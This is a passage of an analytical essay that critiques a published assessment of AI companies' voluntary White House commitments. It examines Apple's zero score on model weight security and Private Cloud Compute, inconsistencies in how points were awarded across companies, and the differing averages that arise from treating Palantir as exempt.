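Three of the 30 indicators cover the weight pledge. To get the cybersecurity point, a company must have controls that specifically protect its model weights, and good general cloud security does not count. Wang and colleagues considered Private Cloud Compute (PCC) but rejected it, writing that it "does not address model weight security". That slightly overstates the point, since some of PCC's restrictions also make it harder to copy weights from a node. But Apple presents those restrictions as protection for user data,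 and the criterion requires controls specific to weights.

To earn the point for insider threats, a company must have a detection program related to its models or AI services. The remaining point is for restricting access to the weights to staff who need it. The researchers found no relevant evidence from Apple on either.

Only five companies clearly earned any points for weight security, and none of them earned all three:

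| Company | Controls protecting weights | Insider threat detection | Restricted access to weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |

Apple earned 4 of the 30 points overall, or 13.3%. It got one for reporting what its models can do, one for publishing AI safety research, and one for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which every signatory had joined. The fourth was for advancing privacy, partly because of PCC. Wang and colleagues counted the same Apple post as evidence for the privacy point but found it insufficient for the weight security point, which is reasonable given what the post is about.

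The next-lowest companies had 11 points, or 36.7%. Part of that gap comes from four indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images, which are unrelated to security. Companies whose flagship models produce neither got all four points by default, while Apple, which offers image generation, got none. Without those indicators, Apple would still be last, with 4 points out of 26, compared with at least 7 for every other company.

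### Whether the researchers applied one standard

Wang and colleagues were strict in the same way with most of the other companies they denied a point. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had written that only authorized employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. The team replied that securing infrastructure is not the same as securing weights, and gave it no point. Inflection also got no point, because it restricted access to data and code but didn't mention weights. IBM and Nvidia sell relevant security services to clients, but neither clearly disclosed using them when training its own models. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats, but the team wanted evidence that it had started.

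The team was also strict with some of the companies that scored higher. OpenAI got no point for insider threats, although the source listed for that score is an article about the company hiring someone to investigate its own employees. Microsoft didn't get the point either, even though it logs requests for access to its AI technology and looks for anomalies, which sounds like at least part of an insider threat program.

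Some of the points the team did award are harder to reconcile with this. Google got the access point for limiting access to staff with a business need, but the source is a Google document about protecting its production services in general, and the team's explanation doesn't mention weights. As summarised in the tables, Google's description is very close to what Cohere had said. Microsoft got the point for controls on its "AI technology", which is also a broad term. OpenAI's point is much better supported, because the company described an internal system, AccessManager, that governs access to sensitive resources, and it listed model weights among them.

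Amazon is perhaps the most useful comparison for Apple. It earned its point by describing weight security on AWS, its cloud service, which, like PCC, runs models for other people. Amazon wrote about protecting weights, whereas Apple wrote about protecting prompts. But AWS is a service for clients, and the team had refused IBM and Nvidia the point because such a service doesn't show how a company treats its own models. Amazon's point looks generous if it rests only on what AWS offers customers.

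Apple could argue that it deserves a point for access because Google received one. Apple's staff can't log in to the PCC nodes that hold its production weights, which is arguably a tighter restriction than a rule about business need. But it would be better to resolve the inconsistency by taking Google's point away, because tight restrictions on live servers don't limit who can reach copies of the weights elsewhere.

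### How much depends on Private Cloud Compute

If the team had accepted PCC as a control that protects weights, Apple would have scored 1 of 3 on weight security, level with Amazon and Google, and 5 of 30 overall (16.7%). If the team had also awarded the access point by the standard it used for Google, Apple would have scored 2 of 3, level with the best companies in the study.

Two debatable decisions therefore separate the bottom of the weight-security ranking from the top. This is a weakness of using three yes-or-no items, which can't reflect that a system protects weights in some places but not others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that binary scores may lose valuable information, but they used them to make the judgements narrower and less subjective. They also published their reasons for the scores so that others could score the evidence differently.

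Apple's last place overall is much less open to doubt. Full marks on weight security would have raised its total only to 7 of 30, or 23.3%. The assessment also considered PCC under the commitment on reporting vulnerabilities, where Apple scored 0 of 2. Apple had extended its bug bounty to PCC by then, but the team held that the program did not include AI systems. That is disputable because PCC exists to run AI models, although Apple pays rewards for breaking into the servers or exposing data, not for making a model misbehave. Even with both of those points and all three for weights, Apple would have had 9 of 30 and still finished last.

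### Two averages for weight security

Wang and colleagues report different average scores for weight security in different versions of their paper. The average is 17% in the abstracts, including the one for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, but 22.9% in the main text of the version published by another conference, on AI, ethics and society. Both the abstracts and that main text put eleven companies at zero.

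The discrepancy comes from Palantir, a data analysis company. One results chart shows it at 0% for weight security, but the table explaining its scores gives it all three points by default because the researchers did not believe the company was a frontier model developer.

The five companies in the table above scored a total of eight points, out of a possible 48 for all 16 signatories. If Palantir scored zero, the average is 8/48, or 16.7%, and eleven companies scored zero. If Palantir got full marks, the average is 11/48, or 22.9%, but only ten companies scored zero. The published text gives the higher average, but also states that eleven companies scored zero and that none got full marks.

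It would make more sense to leave Palantir out of the average. It has no frontier weights to guard, so it can't keep or break this promise, and giving it three points makes the signatories look more open than they were. Without Palantir, the average is 8/45, or 17.8%, so the 17% in the abstracts is the better of the two published figures.

None of this changes Apple's score of zero. Apple's models may not have been at the frontier in 2024 either, but the team did not extend Palantir's exemption to other companies that trail the leaders, such as Cohere and Salesforce. Apple also trains its own models, so it has weights to protect.

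### Objections to the score

Apple may be protecting its weights well without saying so, as the pledge allows. Wang and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because their promises were public and high-profile and they have spoken in favour of transparency. This is a good defence of measuring disclosure, but it doesn't justify treating the result as a measure of security. The researchers sometimes encourage that mistake, as when they describe "systemically poor performance" on weight security.

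The 2025 assessment describes the lack of a reporting requirement as a flaw in the White House's design of the commitments, and suggests that companies could publish a report six months after signing. On that schedule, Apple's first report would have been due in late January 2025, nearly four weeks after the cut-off for the scores.

Companies have a better reason for secrecy about weight security than about most of the other commitments, because a detailed account of how they store weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness might weaken security. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so they conclude that the others could probably disclose more without making themselves less secure. For example, Anthropic earned its insider threat point by indicating that its security standard included such a program, which would probably not help a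 thief. Apple has published source code for parts of PCC, so it can't have a general objection to describing its defences. It does have less reason to describe how it protects its weights, since users need to check how Apple handles their data but don't rely on its weights staying secret.

Apple also signed only about five months before the cut-off, while the other 15 companies had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues mention the difference in a footnote but don't adjust for it. They note that the companies that signed in July 2023 and those that signed that September both had plenty of time, and suggest that the July group scored higher because its business practices fit the commitments better. Apple had much less time, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

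Earlier signatories also had more prompting to report their progress. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review marked the first anniversary of the commitments by asking the original seven companies how they had carried them out, and six replied. Apple signed around that time and wasn't included.

The five-month interval only partly explains Apple's silence. The team credited relevant material from 2023 onwards, even if a company had not yet signed, so a PCC post from before Apple's signature could earn the privacy point. If Apple already restricted access to its weights and watched for insider theft, it could have said so in a paragraph. If it had to build those protections from scratch, five months would be a better excuse, but it would also mean Apple was not yet keeping its pledge.

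The September 2025 revision kept the 2024 cut-off, and the team does not appear to have rescored any company since. The score therefore does not reflect the audit reports on PCC or the move to Google Cloud, though neither would clearly meet the three criteria. Apple does not appear to have responded publicly to the assessment or published an account of how it protects its unreleased weights.
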